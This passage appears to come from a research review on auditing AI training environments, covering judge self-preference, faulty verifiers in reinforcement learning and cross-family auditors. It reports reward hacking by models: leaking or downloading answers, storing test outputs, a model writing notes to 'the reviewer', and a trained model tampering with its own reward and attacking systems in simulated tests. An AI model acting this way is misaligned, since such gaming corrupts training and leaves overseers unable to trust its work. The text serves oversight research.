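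| Judge | Odds ratio for its own errors | Extra acceptance of its own wrong answers | Extra acceptance of its own right answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 3.17 | 14.0 | 13.1 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 5.38 | 36.0 | 10.0 |
| Phi-4-Multimodal | 2.37 | 5.8 | 12.9 |
| MedGemma-1.5-4B | 8.53 | 13.0 | 14.0 |
| Lingshu-7B | 2.32 | 18.7 | 4.8 |
| HuatuoGPT-Vision-7B | 4.36 | 18.1 | 8.1 |

On average, judges accepted their own answers 17.6 points more often when the answers were wrong and 10.5 points more often when they were right. A general preference for their own answers could therefore explain more than half of the increase for wrong answers. The remaining 7.1 points (95% confidence interval 2.2 to 12.0) are specific to errors.

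That remainder comes mostly from a few models. Without Gemma-4, it would average about 3 points, and for Phi-4 and MedGemma it is negative. It also depends on the scale, since HuatuoGPT-Vision shows a difference of 10 points but none when the same figures are expressed as odds. No single model's result was significant on the odds scale after correction for multiple tests. There is strong evidence that models accept their own errors more than other models' errors. The evidence that this goes beyond general self-preference is moderate and holds only on average.

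Another experiment by Jin and colleagues gives better evidence of blind spots. They took 1,503 wrong answers and had each model answer the same question again without seeing its earlier answer. The model repeated the error, or gave an answer compatible with it, 76% of the time, and was right only 8% of the time. A preference for its earlier answer therefore cannot explain the repeated errors.

These judges accepted 71% of their own wrong answers about medical images, and nearly half of their verdicts were wrong. In a smaller comparison, five models accepted wrong answers about medical images 22 to 34 percentage points more often than wrong answers about everyday images. Judges may therefore accept wrong answers much less often in other kinds of work. The main test also compared each model with five others, but did not compare models from the same family with models from different families.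 Its odds ratios apply to a builder and auditor with the same weights. An auditor from the same family with different weights could share fewer of the builder's errors.

### From judging answers to auditing environments

Neither line of research measures environment auditing directly. The preference studies asked judges to score answers or choose between them, mostly on open-ended questions. An auditor that lists faults doesn't give a score that familiarity could raise. Preference could still affect how many faults the auditor reports or how severely it rates them, but neither study tested that.

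The false-acceptance studies are closer to auditing, because their judges had to accept or reject work that was sometimes wrong, and the errors were the models' own rather than planted. But the judges assessed one proposed answer to one question at a time, while an auditor first has to work out where in an environment a fault might be. An auditor could therefore miss more than these judges did.

However, an auditor can run programs, while the judges in both studies could only reason about what they saw. Running them might expose many faults that a related model would miss by reading, but not a misreading that also shaped the auditor's own test programs.

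The choice of models also limits this evidence. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* tested models with between half a billion and 72 billion parameters, and most judges in the other studies were also small or are now several generations old. Within that range, stronger solvers accepted more of their own family's errors, but no one has shown that the trend continues among the models that now build and audit environments.

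Jin and colleagues' design would also work for environments, with each model auditing every environment that it and the others had built. If each family included at least two models, the same kind of regression could separately estimate how often an auditor approves faulty environments built by itself, by another model in its family, and by an unrelated model.

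## What training does with a fault that nobody caught

An environment that passes its audit goes into training with whatever faults the audit missed. Some do no harm, such as an accessible folder of tests that the policy never opens. The damage depends on whether the policy encounters the fault during its attempts and, if it does, on how strongly the reward reinforces the result.

### Finding a fault by accident

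One argument for auditing with a model from the policy's own family is that related models tend to try similar things. If the auditor opens the tests folder while working on a task, the policy probably will too, and the developer can block access to the folder before training starts. An unrelated auditor might report exploits that the policy would never attempt and miss the ones it would. A shared blind spot may even protect the policy, because the policy may also fail to find a shortcut that the builder and auditor both missed.

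This argument is weaker for training, because the policy makes far more attempts than an auditor and its habits change as it trains. Suppose an exploit succeeds by chance once in 10,000 attempts. An auditor that makes 100 attempts has a 1% chance of finding it (1 − 0.9999¹⁰⁰). Now suppose 160 tasks from the same builder have the fault, and the policy attempts each one eight times per pass through the data. Over ten passes it makes 12,800 attempts, and the chance that at least one succeeds is 72%. The table repeats the calculation for other success rates.

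| Chance that one attempt succeeds | Found in 100 audit attempts | Found in 12,800 training attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 9.5% | over 99.9% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1.0% | 72% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.01% | 1.3% |

The bottom row, where a shared blind spot protects the policy, assumes that the success rate stays at one in a million throughout training. Reward on other tasks can raise that rate, for example by teaching the policy to search the file system before it starts work. If the rate rose to 1 in 10,000 halfway through the 12,800 attempts, the chance of finding the exploit would be 48% instead of 1.3%. A policy that becomes more capable during training may also find exploits that the auditor could not. In Rajan's audit of coding tasks, Claude Sonnet 5.5 found exploits in more than twice as many tasks as Claude Sonnet 4, although both belong to the same family.

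The auditor's advantage is that it can look for exploits on purpose. To match the 72% with only 100 attempts, it would need to succeed about once in 79 attempts. That rate is plausible for an open tests folder, which a model can find by listing the files, but much less plausible for a fault that the auditor does not regard as one.

In the download environment, the policy doesn't have to search for the rewarded mistake, because most of its attempts already follow the shared misreading. An obscure shortcut is different, because a shared blind spot can keep the policy from finding it.

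Once an exploit has worked, how strongly training reinforces it depends on the other attempts at the same task. If one of eight attempts earns 1 through an exploit and the other seven earn 0, the exploit's weight (its reward minus the group average) is +0.875. If the other seven solved the task honestly, its weight is zero. Training therefore reinforces exploits most on tasks that the policy cannot yet do. A checker that rejects correct work makes this worse, because exploits may then be the only attempts that earn anything. Anthropic reports that environments which allow cheating, or are impossible to solve without it, contribute disproportionately to misaligned behaviour.

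### How reward strengthens an accepted error

*Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) works out when training with a faulty checker makes a model worse. RLVR is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which come from an automated check. The paper divides a policy's attempts into correct ones, accepted errors and rejected ones, and assumes that the checker never rejects correct work. If p is the share of attempts that the checker accepts, and q is the share of those that are wrong, then the average reward is p and the share of all attempts that are correct is p(1 − q). Training pushes p up, but for a given p the reward doesn't depend on q.

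Suppose the checker accepts 60% of attempts and half of those are wrong, so 30% of all attempts are correct. If acceptance rises to 62% and the wrong share to 53%, the average reward has gone up while correctness has fallen to 29.1%. In general, correctness falls when

p × (rate of change of q) > (1 − q) × (rate of change of p)

The left side is the correctness lost as accepted work shifts towards errors, and the right side is the correctness gained because the checker accepts more work overall.

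Moya and colleagues also derive what makes errors gain on correct work. Let P_H be the probability of an accepted error and P_G the probability of a correct attempt. Let h, g and n be the gradients of the log-probabilities of accepted errors, correct attempts and rejected attempts. Each gradient points in the direction in which a change to the model's weights raises that log-probability fastest. Then

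rate of change of log(P_H / P_G) = p(1 − p) × [(h − g)·(g − n) + q|h − g|²]

The term with q is never negative. It grows with q because accepted errors contribute to each update in proportion to their share of the accepted work, so errors that are already common tend to become more common. The other term can be positive or negative. For example, if correct answers tend to be shorter than rejected ones, the update favours short answers. This favours accepted errors if they are even shorter than the correct answers, but works against them if they are longer, and that effect may outweigh the term with q.

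Moya and colleagues simulated a simple learner that chose among fixed responses, and the outcome depended on what share of the accepted responses were wrong at the start. When half were wrong, correctness fell throughout training. At 30%, it rose and then fell, and at 10%, it kept rising along with the reward. An accepted error that is rare at the start therefore doesn't always take over, at least within the length of training they simulated.

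They then tested Qwen2-0.5B, a real language model with about half a billion parameters. Each task gave it six digits and a rule for replacing each digit with two digits, so the right answer had 12 digits. The checker checked only the last two. Each prompt also contained a hint with the right last two digits and a wrong beginning, so the model could earn full reward by copying the hint. The researchers first trained the model on a mixture of correct solutions, copied hints and rejected answers. They then ran 20 rounds of reinforcement learning with 16 attempts in each.

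| | Accepted by the checker | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 69.5% | 30.5% |
| After it, without audits | 99.4% | 2.2% |
| After it, with every accepted answer audited | 98.9% | 97.2% |
| After it, with a quarter of accepted answers audited | 99.5% | 95.2% |

All five runs without audits showed the same reversal. A developer who watched only the reward would have seen near-perfect results from a model that got almost every answer wrong.

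The researchers audited accepted answers to check whether they were correct, then used the results to steer each update away from accepted errors. They first removed the part of the correction that would have changed how much work the checker accepted. Auditing a quarter of the accepted answers took about 72 audits per run instead of 293. A simpler correction that kept this part reached similar final correctness but took longer.

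The digit task shows that reward can amplify an error within 320 attempts. It doesn't show how a model discovers one, because the researchers had taught the model to copy the hint, and accepted errors already outnumbered correct answers when reinforcement learning began (39.1% against 30.5%). Moya and colleagues cite an experiment on discovery by Helff and others, which used tasks where a model must infer a general rule from labelled examples. Models trained with reinforcement learning often skipped the rule and listed the label of each example, which satisfied the checker.

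The result with a quarter of answers audited may also be too optimistic for an auditor with a blind spot. The researchers chose the answers at random and every audit was right, so any kind of accepted error could be caught. An auditor with a blind spot approves the same kind of error every time, however many answers it checks. Another of their simulations is closer to this case, because the audits covered only a fixed set of errors. When that set was small, accepted errors remained common after training, and only wider coverage brought them close to zero.

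A developer can't make up for missing audits by studying the training record. Moya and colleagues prove that the record is statistically the same whether all the accepted work is correct or some of it is wrong, because correctness affects training only through the checker's rewards. In the download case, the attempts, rewards and updates would be the same whether the documentation meant three requests or four.

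### Faults that came to light during training

General Reasoning, an AI company, trained a 120-billion-parameter model in 147 environments to work in teams of up to nine agents. It audited the environments before launch. During the run it nevertheless made 305 fixes across 114 environment repositories, as Zarov, Course and colleagues report in *Avalon-M1* (2026). Every one to three days, they examined the logs of between 10,000 and 100,000 sessions in four ways:

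- They looked for events that should never happen, such as a session that ended twice or a reward that was not a finite number.
- They counted the sessions lost to software failures. If a failure produces a score of zero, training treats the zero as a verdict on the work.
- They searched the agents' commands and the resulting outputs for signs of cheating, such as reading the checker's files or looking up later versions of the code.
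- They looked for large groups of sessions with exactly the same score, and reconstructed the three best submissions in each environment to see how they worked.

Repeated scores exposed a fault in an environment where the task was to write an interpreter, a program that runs other programs. Of 225 sessions, 53 ended on the same score, which a submission could earn by printing an error for every input. That score was 75% of the best honest result. The most widespread problem was leakage, with 60 environments returning some form of the reference answer to the model, often in feedback. About 34 had grading mistakes, such as wrong references or tasks that no submission could pass, though these categories overlap.

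Closing one shortcut often led the agents to another. After the developers removed later versions of the code from one set of tasks, agents in 24 of 66 sessions downloaded the repository or the fix from GitHub instead. Those sessions averaged 0.58, compared with 0.05 for the rest. In an environment where the task was to build a compiler, the checker renamed parts of the test programs to catch submissions that only stored the answers. One agent stored its answers in a form that didn't depend on names and scored 1,247, while the best honest submission scored 289.

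Zarov and colleagues call the policy "the most thorough auditor" because many kinds of fault first appeared in training sessions rather than in code review. This fits the argument about the number of attempts. However, they did not compare auditors from different families, and their 305 fixes include software failures as well as reward faults, so the count does not measure how many faults a related auditor would miss.

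Their log checks are also better suited to catching shortcuts than misreadings. An agent that downloads a fix leaves a command in the log, but the log shows nothing unusual when a program follows a shared misreading.

One of their cases supports using an auditor from the policy's family. In a cricket-betting environment, the model's bets won 61.8% of the time, compared with 57.5% for a calibrated market, which suggests that it may have memorized results from its training data. Inspecting the environment's files would not reveal this leak. An auditor trained on the same data could check whether it had memorized the results too, but one trained on different data might not have memorized them.

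Training can also spread a habit beyond the environments where the model learned it. In February 2026, Anthropic discarded three days of reinforcement learning on Claude Mythos Preview after it saw signs of reward hacking. The model was adding too many caveats to earn the honesty reward, and it had begun to leave notes to "the reviewer" in its code comments and replies. Some environments mentioned a reviewer, but the model wrote the notes even on tasks that didn't. Anthropic returned to a checkpoint from before the model had learned the behaviour, and changed the environments before resuming. The rollback depended on someone noticing odd text within days, and a plausible but mistaken program would be harder to notice.

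Anthropic later trained a model comparable to its Opus models on 80 real environments with known weaknesses. Models had exploited some of them in earlier runs, and quality reviews had found the others exploitable. In simulated tests, the trained model was willing to do serious harm to complete a task or raise its score, including attacking computer systems and tampering with its own reward. In *Training a misaligned reward seeker*, Qi, Wright and colleagues (2026) report that the checkpoint from before this training never carried out unauthorised attacks. In tests without a clear grader, the trained model appeared aligned, and they found no evidence that it tried to preserve itself or sabotage research.

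The comparison with the earlier checkpoint makes the faulty environments a likely cause. But all 80 were known to be exploitable, and the experiment doesn't show how many faulty environments it would take to produce similar behaviour in an ordinary training run. It also concerns cheating, which may have different effects from an honest misreading. A policy that earns reward for sending three requests may learn only the wrong rule about retries, without learning to pursue reward more generally.

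A model that has learned to cheat may still pass ordinary tests and go on to build or audit environments. Qi and colleagues found it very hard to detect their model's misalignment with normal behavioural tests. In a later assessment of its cybersecurity incidents, Anthropic wrote that its pre-release audits had not indicated misalignment that severe.

### How a fault could reach the next generation

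A trained model that later writes or audits environments keeps the habits that training strengthened. Suppose a model reads "retry up to three times" as three requests 75% of the time, as the policy did in its eight attempts. If one copy builds an environment and another audits it, each interpreting the phrase independently, the chance that both misread it is 0.75 × 0.75, or 56%. If training on faulty environments raises the misreading rate to 95%, the chance that both misread it in the next environment is 90%. These figures are invented. Neither Moya and colleagues nor the two companies followed a fault into a second generation of environments.

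A successor with new weights could inherit the habit through distillation, by imitating the older model's mistaken programs and tests. Less obviously, a trait could also pass through unrelated data. Cloud and others reported this effect in 2025 and called it subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the procedure. Researchers instruct a teacher model to love cats, for example, and ask it to continue sequences of numbers. They discard any output that contains anything other than numbers, then train a student on the rest without the instruction. The student may then name cats as its favourite animal more often than before.

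One explanation of subliminal learning, which Nief and colleagues credit to Zur and others, is that some of a model's outputs are entangled, so making one word more likely also makes certain unrelated words or numbers more likely. If so, the student should pick up the teacher's trait only if its own outputs are entangled in a similar way. That is most likely when the two start from the same weights, so subliminal learning would mainly be a risk between closely related models.

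The effect is fragile even then. Nief and colleagues mostly used LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original model unchanged. In one test with a Qwen model and its default system prompt (the standing instruction that precedes a conversation), the share of answers that mentioned wolves rose from 8.9% to 50.4%. The share was only 10.3% with 16 times as many added weights, and 12.9% with the original number of added weights but no system prompt during the test. The effect disappeared when the researchers trained all of the model's weights, and they did not find it in Llama 3.1.

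Developers who train all of a model's weights therefore have less reason to worry about subliminal learning than the original result suggested. The tested traits were also tastes, such as a favourite animal or band, and a blind spot for a kind of fault may not transfer in the same way. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) found that transfer follows clusters of related traits, so a student may acquire more than the trait under study, but this doesn't show that it can acquire a misreading.

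There is better evidence for preference leakage, in which a judge model overrates a student model because the judge is related to the model that wrote the student's training data. In *Preference Leakage*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answer 30,000 prompts, and trained copies of two smaller models on each set of answers. The three large models then acted as judges, comparing the students' answers to other questions.

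The preference leakage score measures how much more often a student wins when its own teacher is the judge. If a student wins 60% of comparisons judged by its own teacher and 40% of those judged by the other student's teacher, the average is 50%, and the student's score is (60 − 50) / 50 = 20%. The final score is the average of the two students' scores. The table shows how the score for students of GPT-4o and Gemini changed with the relationship between the judge and the model that wrote the training data.

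| Relationship | Leakage score |
|---|---|
| The judge wrote the data | 23.6% |
| A model trained on the judge's output wrote the data | 19.3% to 22.3% |
| Same series, such as GPT-4o and GPT-4 Turbo | 8.9% |
| Same developer but a different series, such as GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 Turbo | 2.8% |

The preference therefore remained almost as strong after an extra generation of training, while a shared developer alone had little effect. The scores were close to zero for students of GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 (−0.1% and 1.7%). The two judges rated those students similarly, which could mean that neither was biased or that both had the same bias.

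The judges could not reliably recognise their own students' answers, so hiding which model wrote an answer would probably not remove the preference. The score was 23.6% when the students imitated the teacher's answers, but only 5.2% when they learned from the teacher's choices between pairs of answers. Li and colleagues did not test reinforcement learning in environments, where the policy learns from rewards and need not copy the builder's text, so the preference could be weaker there.

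A leakage score doesn't show whether the judge was wrong. In a further test, Li and colleagues used human verdicts on comparisons between a student of GPT-4 and another model. They measured how often GPT-4 chose the student's answer when people preferred the other one, and subtracted how often it made the opposite mistake. The difference was 17.8 points in the student's favour, and a correction based on separate examples reduced it to 7.3. This test is closer to an audit, but the judge still only had to choose between two answers, not find a fault.

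The table separates the parts of the full loop that these experiments show from those that remain inferences.

| Link in the loop | What experiments or training runs show | What remains inferred |
|---|---|---|
| A related auditor misses the builder's fault | Jin and colleagues found that judges accept their own wrong answers more readily than other models' | The same happens with whole environments, and between relatives with different weights |
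| The policy runs into the fault | Zarov and colleagues found many exploits in training logs | Faults that a related builder and auditor both missed come to light as often |
| Reward strengthens the mistake | Moya and colleagues saw correctness collapse in a small model | A shared misreading grows in the same way in a large model |
| The behaviour spreads to other tasks | Anthropic saw this with reward hacking | Honest misreadings also spread |
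| The next model inherits the blind spot | Tastes can pass from teacher to student, and judges favour their relatives' students | Blind spots for faults pass on too |
| The next generation of environments has more of the same fault | None of these studies tested this | The whole link |

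## Auditing with a model from another family

If related models share blind spots, one remedy is to have a model from another family do the second audit. How much this helps depends on whether the new auditor catches the faults the first one missed, which its own miss rate doesn't predict well.

### Choosing a second auditor

In the earlier worked example, auditor A missed 140 of 1,000 faults, and 95 of those were in its blind spot. The table shows the faults that would remain with each of five possible second auditors, if the developer investigates everything either auditor reports.

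| Second auditor | Its own miss rate | Missed by both |
|---|---|---|
| Has the same blind spot as A | 14% | 9.25% |
| Shares half of A's blind spot | 14% | 5.2% |
| Misses 30% of every kind of fault | 30% | 4.2% |
| Misses 14% of every kind of fault | 14% | 1.96% |
| Has a blind spot for a different 10% of faults | 14% | 1.15% |

In the last case, 100 faults are in A's blind spot, 100 are in the second auditor's, and 800 are in neither. Each auditor misses 95% of the faults in its own blind spot and 5% of all others. Together they therefore miss 4.75 faults in each blind spot (100 × 0.95 × 0.05) and 2 of the rest (800 × 0.05 × 0.05), or 11.5 in total. That is fewer than independent auditors would miss, because each auditor catches most of the faults in the other's blind spot.

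The auditor that misses 30% of every kind of fault scores worst when tested alone, but it leaves fewer than half as many faults as a copy of A would. An auditor with no blind spot could miss up to 66% of all faults before the copy became the better choice.

A developer can compare candidate auditors using only a set of faults that A is known to have missed. The copy would miss 66% of them and the auditor with a different blind spot about 8%, so out of 30 such faults, the copy would be expected to miss about 20 and the other auditor 2 or 3. Some of these faults can be found through training runs, as when General Reasoning found problems in its logs that its pre-launch audit had not caught. The set leaves out faults that nobody has noticed yet, which may include the ones that every available auditor misses.

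Accuracy can also be a poor guide when choosing judges. *Calibrate, Don't Curate* (Li, 2026) compared keeping only the most accurate judges with using the whole panel, and found that discarding the weaker judges could make probabilities estimated from a labelled sample less reliable.

### Two families voting on the right answer

*X-Coder* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested a mixture of model families in a pipeline that builds training tasks. Language models write programming-contest problems, solutions and test inputs. The pipeline then runs several solutions on each input and takes the most common result as the expected output. If most of the solutions share a misreading of the problem, the checker's expected outputs will reflect that misreading.

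For the comparison, the researchers used 500 real contest problems with known answers. They kept the problems and test inputs the same and changed only which solutions were included in the vote.

| Solutions in the vote | Expected outputs that were correct |
|---|---|
| Four from DeepSeek-R1 | 89.91% |
| Two from DeepSeek-R1 and two from Qwen3 | 92.55% |
| Four from DeepSeek-R1 and four from Qwen3 | 92.94% |

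Replacing two of the four DeepSeek solutions raised accuracy by 2.64 points and removed about a quarter of the errors. Adding more solutions from the same model helped less. In a separate test, going from 4 to 16 DeepSeek solutions raised accuracy from 94.39% to 95.13%, which removed about an eighth of the errors. On problems from the contest site CodeChef, accuracy stayed at 92.80% with 4, 8 or 16 solutions.

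Wu and colleagues did not test four solutions from Qwen3 alone, so part or all of the gain from mixing families could come from Qwen3 being better at these problems. The two tests also give different results for four DeepSeek solutions, 89.91% and 94.39%, and the paper does not explain why. That 4.48-point difference is larger than the 2.64-point gain from mixing families, so the gain is meaningful only as a comparison within the first test.

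People then audited 150 of the pipeline's own synthetic tasks. They judged 90.0% of the tasks to be well defined, and found that the chosen solution and the voted outputs were each correct for 87.3%. One fault caused 94% of the wrong outputs. Some tasks asked for a function without specifying how the program should read input and print results, and their tests had an empty expected output. Presumably the solutions defined the function and printed nothing, so they agreed perfectly regardless of which model had written them. Using a second family had not prevented this fault, so the researchers added a simple filter that detects empty outputs without using a model.

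### Dependence among ten judges

The contest problems had known answers, which most audits lack. Balasubramanian, Podkopaev and Kasiviswanathan (2026), in *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models*, estimate how strongly judges depend on one another without an answer key. Their method borrows the Ising model from physics, where it describes how neighbouring magnets influence each other. Each judge votes 1 or 0 on an item, and the probability of a set of votes, given the true answer, is proportional to

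exp(Σ hⱼJⱼ + Σ WⱼₖJⱼJₖ)

Here Jⱼ is the vote of judge j, and hⱼ sets how readily that judge votes 1. The second sum runs over all pairs of judges, and Wⱼₖ is the coupling between judges j and k. Changing judge k's vote from 0 to 1, with the other votes fixed, multiplies the odds that judge j votes 1 by e to the power Wⱼₖ. A coupling of 0 leaves the odds unchanged, and a coupling of 0.4 makes them about 1.5 times as high. Because the formula is conditional on the true answer, two judges that agree only because both are usually right have a coupling of 0.

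The ten judges, from Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and DeepSeek, decided whether a passage answered a question, whether a comment was toxic, and whether a summary of a news article was correct. About half of the summaries contained deliberately added factual errors, so the summary task is the closest of the three to an audit. The table shows the average couplings that Balasubramanian and colleagues reported at ICML 2026.

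| Pair of judges | Relevance | Toxicity | Summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both Anthropic | 0.400 | 0.441 | 0.316 |
| Both Meta | 0.397 | 0.488 | 0.152 |
| Both DeepSeek | 0.475 | 0.572 | 0.098 |
| Different families | 0.375 | 0.296 | 0.111 |

Couplings within a family exceeded those across families in eight of the nine comparisons, although the researchers conclude that they do so consistently. The exception was the DeepSeek judges on summaries, whose coupling of 0.098 was below the cross-family average of 0.111. The size of the gap also varied a great deal. On summaries, the coupling between Anthropic judges was nearly three times the cross-family figure, but on relevance, an Anthropic judge was almost as closely coupled to a judge from another family as to another Anthropic judge, so changing families would have gained little.

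These differences are hard to interpret precisely, because the researchers gave no margins of error and no figure for the pair of OpenAI judges. The method also infers the true answers from the votes, so if all ten judges make the same mistake, it may count that mistake as the correct answer and detect no dependence. Difficult items or a shared prompt can also cause couplings, and using a new model family would not remove either cause.

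### Surprise as a warning sign

A second model can also reveal a possible error without giving a verdict. Gorbett and Jana (2026), in *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal*, had one model answer a question and a second model read the answer. They then measured how improbable the second model found each token. For an answer of T tokens, to which the second model gives probabilities p₁ to p_T, the score is

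cross-model perplexity = exp(−(1/T) × Σ log pₜ)

If the second model gives each of four tokens a probability of 50%, the score is 2. If it instead gives one of those tokens a probability of 0.1%, the score rises to about 9.5, which suggests a mistake. In the download example, an auditor that predicted four requests might give the 3 in the test a low probability, while an auditor that shared the misreading would not.

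Gorbett and Jana tested seven small models from five families, ranging from 270 million to 8 billion parameters. They scored each signal by the chance that it ranks a randomly chosen wrong answer as more suspicious than a randomly chosen right one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, cross-model perplexity averaged 0.73, compared with 0.59 for the answering model's own uncertainty. The advantage was smaller on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems (0.62 against 0.58). On TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, the answering model's own uncertainty did better on average, whether or not the models saw a passage containing the answer.

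The worst result was a score of 0.42, when Qwen-7B evaluated Mistral-7B's trivia answers. Qwen tended to assign wrong answers a higher probability than right ones. Gorbett and Jana suggest that the two models had similar knowledge gaps. However, the score was even lower, at 0.30, when they used the probabilities Mistral assigned to its own answers. The measure may therefore have worked badly on these answers, for instance by penalising unusual wording.

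The paper attributes the success on MMLU to differences between families, because the signal did not depend on how much more accurate the second model was. Its own results give reason to doubt this. In seven cases, a larger model from the small model's own family and a similarly large model from another family both read the small model's answers. The model from the same family gave the better signal every time.

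| Test | Model that answered | Read by a larger relative | Read by another family |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | Qwen-0.5B | 0.841 | 0.749 |
| MMLU | Llama-1B | 0.817 | 0.786 |
| TriviaQA with passages | Qwen-0.5B | 0.816 | 0.616 |
| TriviaQA without passages | Qwen-0.5B | 0.793 | 0.776 |
| TriviaQA without passages | Llama-1B | 0.938 | 0.738 |
| GSM8K | Qwen-0.5B | 0.664 | 0.644 |
| GSM8K | Llama-1B | 0.653 | 0.652 |

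In three of the seven cases, the same-family model was less accurate at the task than the model from another family, so greater ability cannot explain the whole pattern. The wording may be familiar to a same-family model, which would leave content errors as the main source of surprise. None of the pairs matched models of similar size from the same family, so the experiment cannot show what happens when the builder and auditor are equally capable and from the same family.

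Having the second model answer the question itself and comparing the two answers worked better, reaching 0.90 on GSM8K, but it takes more computing. On GSM8K and MMLU, Qwen-7B was more accurate than Llama-3-8B and was the better check on both small models, regardless of family. Asking the second model whether an answer was correct gave results close to chance on MMLU and TriviaQA. These results favour having an environment's outside auditor attempt the task without seeing the reference solution, then investigating any difference between the two solutions.

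The surprise score would need changes before it could work on whole environments. Most answers in the experiment were only a few tokens long. If a test file has 400 tokens and the auditor assigns a probability of 50% to each of 399 of them, lowering the remaining token from 50% to 0.1% raises the score only from 2.00 to 2.03. A developer could instead score only the lines that decide the reward, but would first have to know which lines those are.

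### The experiment that is missing

As of October 2026, no one appears to have published an experiment that changes only the auditor's family and counts the faults each auditor finds in real training environments. The case for switching families rests on related results, such as the larger gains Lu and colleagues found when judges checked another family's answers.

*Training Needs Trustworthy Worlds* has the materials closest to those needed to test cross-family auditing. It measured how many hand-labelled defects each checking method found on generated websites, but it compared methods, not model families. Running auditors from several families on the same websites would directly measure how often they miss the same defects. Testing for blind spots shared by builder and auditor would also require websites built by each of those families.

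*When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) compares three model families in a study of reward checks that accept wrong work, but it appears to vary the family of the policy, not the auditor. Sion and April changed the family of the model that wrote tests and saw no improvement over the builder's own tests, though they tried only one outside model, on planted faults.

### Different developers, similar errors

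A model from another developer may catch fewer additional errors than one would expect. Kim and colleagues found strong agreement on wrong answers between models from different companies, and *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) reports the same for current judges. On RewardBench, where a judge picks the better of two answers, the average correlation between models' errors was 0.42 for frontier models from different providers and 0.40 for pairs of Gemini models. On this test, a developer would have gained no independence by replacing a second Gemini judge with a typical frontier model from another provider.

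A standard formula shows how much such a correlation costs. If n judges are equally accurate and every pair has an error correlation of ρ, their average vote is as informative as that of

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent judges. Six judges with a correlation of 0.42 are therefore worth about 1.9, and no number of additional judges with the same correlation could raise the total above 2.4. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* puts its six frontier judges at 1.88 effective votes. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found between 2.0 and 2.5 for nine judges from seven families, who answered questions about whether one statement follows from another. Adding judges beyond the fifth made almost no difference.

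Adding five weaker, open-weight judges to the six frontier judges in *Agreement Overstates Evidence* roughly doubled the effective number of votes on RewardBench, to 3.83, and raised it from 1.96 to 3.11 on a set of safety comparisons. The weaker judges may have helped more than additional strong ones would have, much like the auditor in the first table that misses 30% of faults but has no blind spot. However, the larger panel's majority vote was not always the most accurate, because the extra judges also added errors.

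Models from different families can also have learned from the same teacher. X-Coder trained a Llama model and several Qwen models on the same 200,000 tasks, with solutions by DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3. On one set of contest problems, this raised the Llama model's score from 11.8% to 42.7%, and reinforcement learning on the same synthetic tests then raised it to 47.8%. Most of its skill at these problems therefore came from the teachers that also trained the Qwen models. Nobody measured whether the models' mistakes became more alike, but a developer who used the Llama model to audit one of the Qwen models would have reason to worry that they had. With a closed model, the developer might not know about the shared teacher.

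### When the majority outvotes the right auditor

Even an auditor with different blind spots helps only if the developer acts on what it finds. Suppose a panel consists of two copies of auditor A and one outsider. Each copy has a 5% chance of noticing a fault in A's blind spot, and the outsider has a 95% chance. The panel misses the fault 91% of the time if two of the three must report it before the developer investigates, but 4.5% of the time if a single report is enough.

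Acting on every report produces more false alarms. If each auditor independently flags 5% of sound environments by mistake, the developer has to investigate 14% of sound environments under the single-report rule and 0.7% under the majority rule. A compromise is to count the two copies as one vote, so that the auditor from the other family is not automatically outvoted.

Balasubramanian and colleagues prove that a method that combines judges' votes as if they were independent can keep making errors no matter how many judges are added, even when each judge is better than chance. In their construction, there are two kinds of item. On one kind, the judges tend to agree with each other, and sometimes they all agree on the wrong answer. If half of the items are of that kind and the judges agree on the wrong answer for 20% of them, the error rate approaches 10% as judges are added. A method that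 models the dependence between judges can bring the error rate to zero, because it can identify the kind of item from how strongly the judges agree.

The paper illustrates the principle with three judges, two of which tend to agree when the right answer is 0 and disagree when it is 1. If those two vote 1 and the third votes 0, the majority answer is 1, but their agreement is evidence for 0. With the ten real judges, modelling the couplings raised accuracy over a weighted majority vote from 82.0% to 91.2% on relevance, from 69.4% to 79.2% on toxicity and from 73.7% to 80.1% on summaries. The method still learns only from the votes, so it offers little protection against a mistake that every judge makes.

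*CARE* (Zhao, Shin and colleagues, 2026) similarly argues that taking a majority vote or an average can strengthen a preference that all the judges share, such as one for longer answers. An auditing panel that trusts thorough-looking test suites could likewise approve long but mistaken ones.

### Showing environments to a rival

Some developers may be unable to use the auditor they would prefer. An outside audit means sending an environment's instructions, tests and reference solutions to another company's servers, and these reveal which skills the developer is training and how it rewards them. Sellers may forbid developers from sharing environments bought under an exclusive contract. The other company's terms of service could also restrict the use of its model in building a competitor.

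These obstacles do not rule out the practice. Wu and colleagues had GPT-5 attempt their synthetic tasks and removed those on which it failed every test, about 36.9% of the total. GLM-5's developers also used models from OpenAI and Google to select problems. Both groups were checking individual problems, which may be less sensitive than a full environment with its tools, data and scoring rules.

A developer can avoid disclosing its environments to another company by running that company's open-weight model on its own machines. This auditor may be weaker than the best closed models, but the RewardBench results suggest that its errors may differ more from those of a frontier builder. The developer would still have to test it on faults that the existing auditor has missed, since an open-weight model may have been trained on outputs from the builder or from the same teacher model.

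## Auditing with the same model prompted in other ways

A developer that has only its own model for auditing can still prompt it in different ways. This helps catch faults that the model detects under some prompts and misses under others, but not faults that it misses under every prompt the developer tries.

The fault in the download environment could be of either kind. The developer could ask an auditor that shares the misreading to list every reasonable interpretation of "retry up to three times" and count the requests under each. If the auditor lists both readings, the developer will see that the tests enforce only one. If it lists only the three-request reading however the developer asks, the fault stays hidden.

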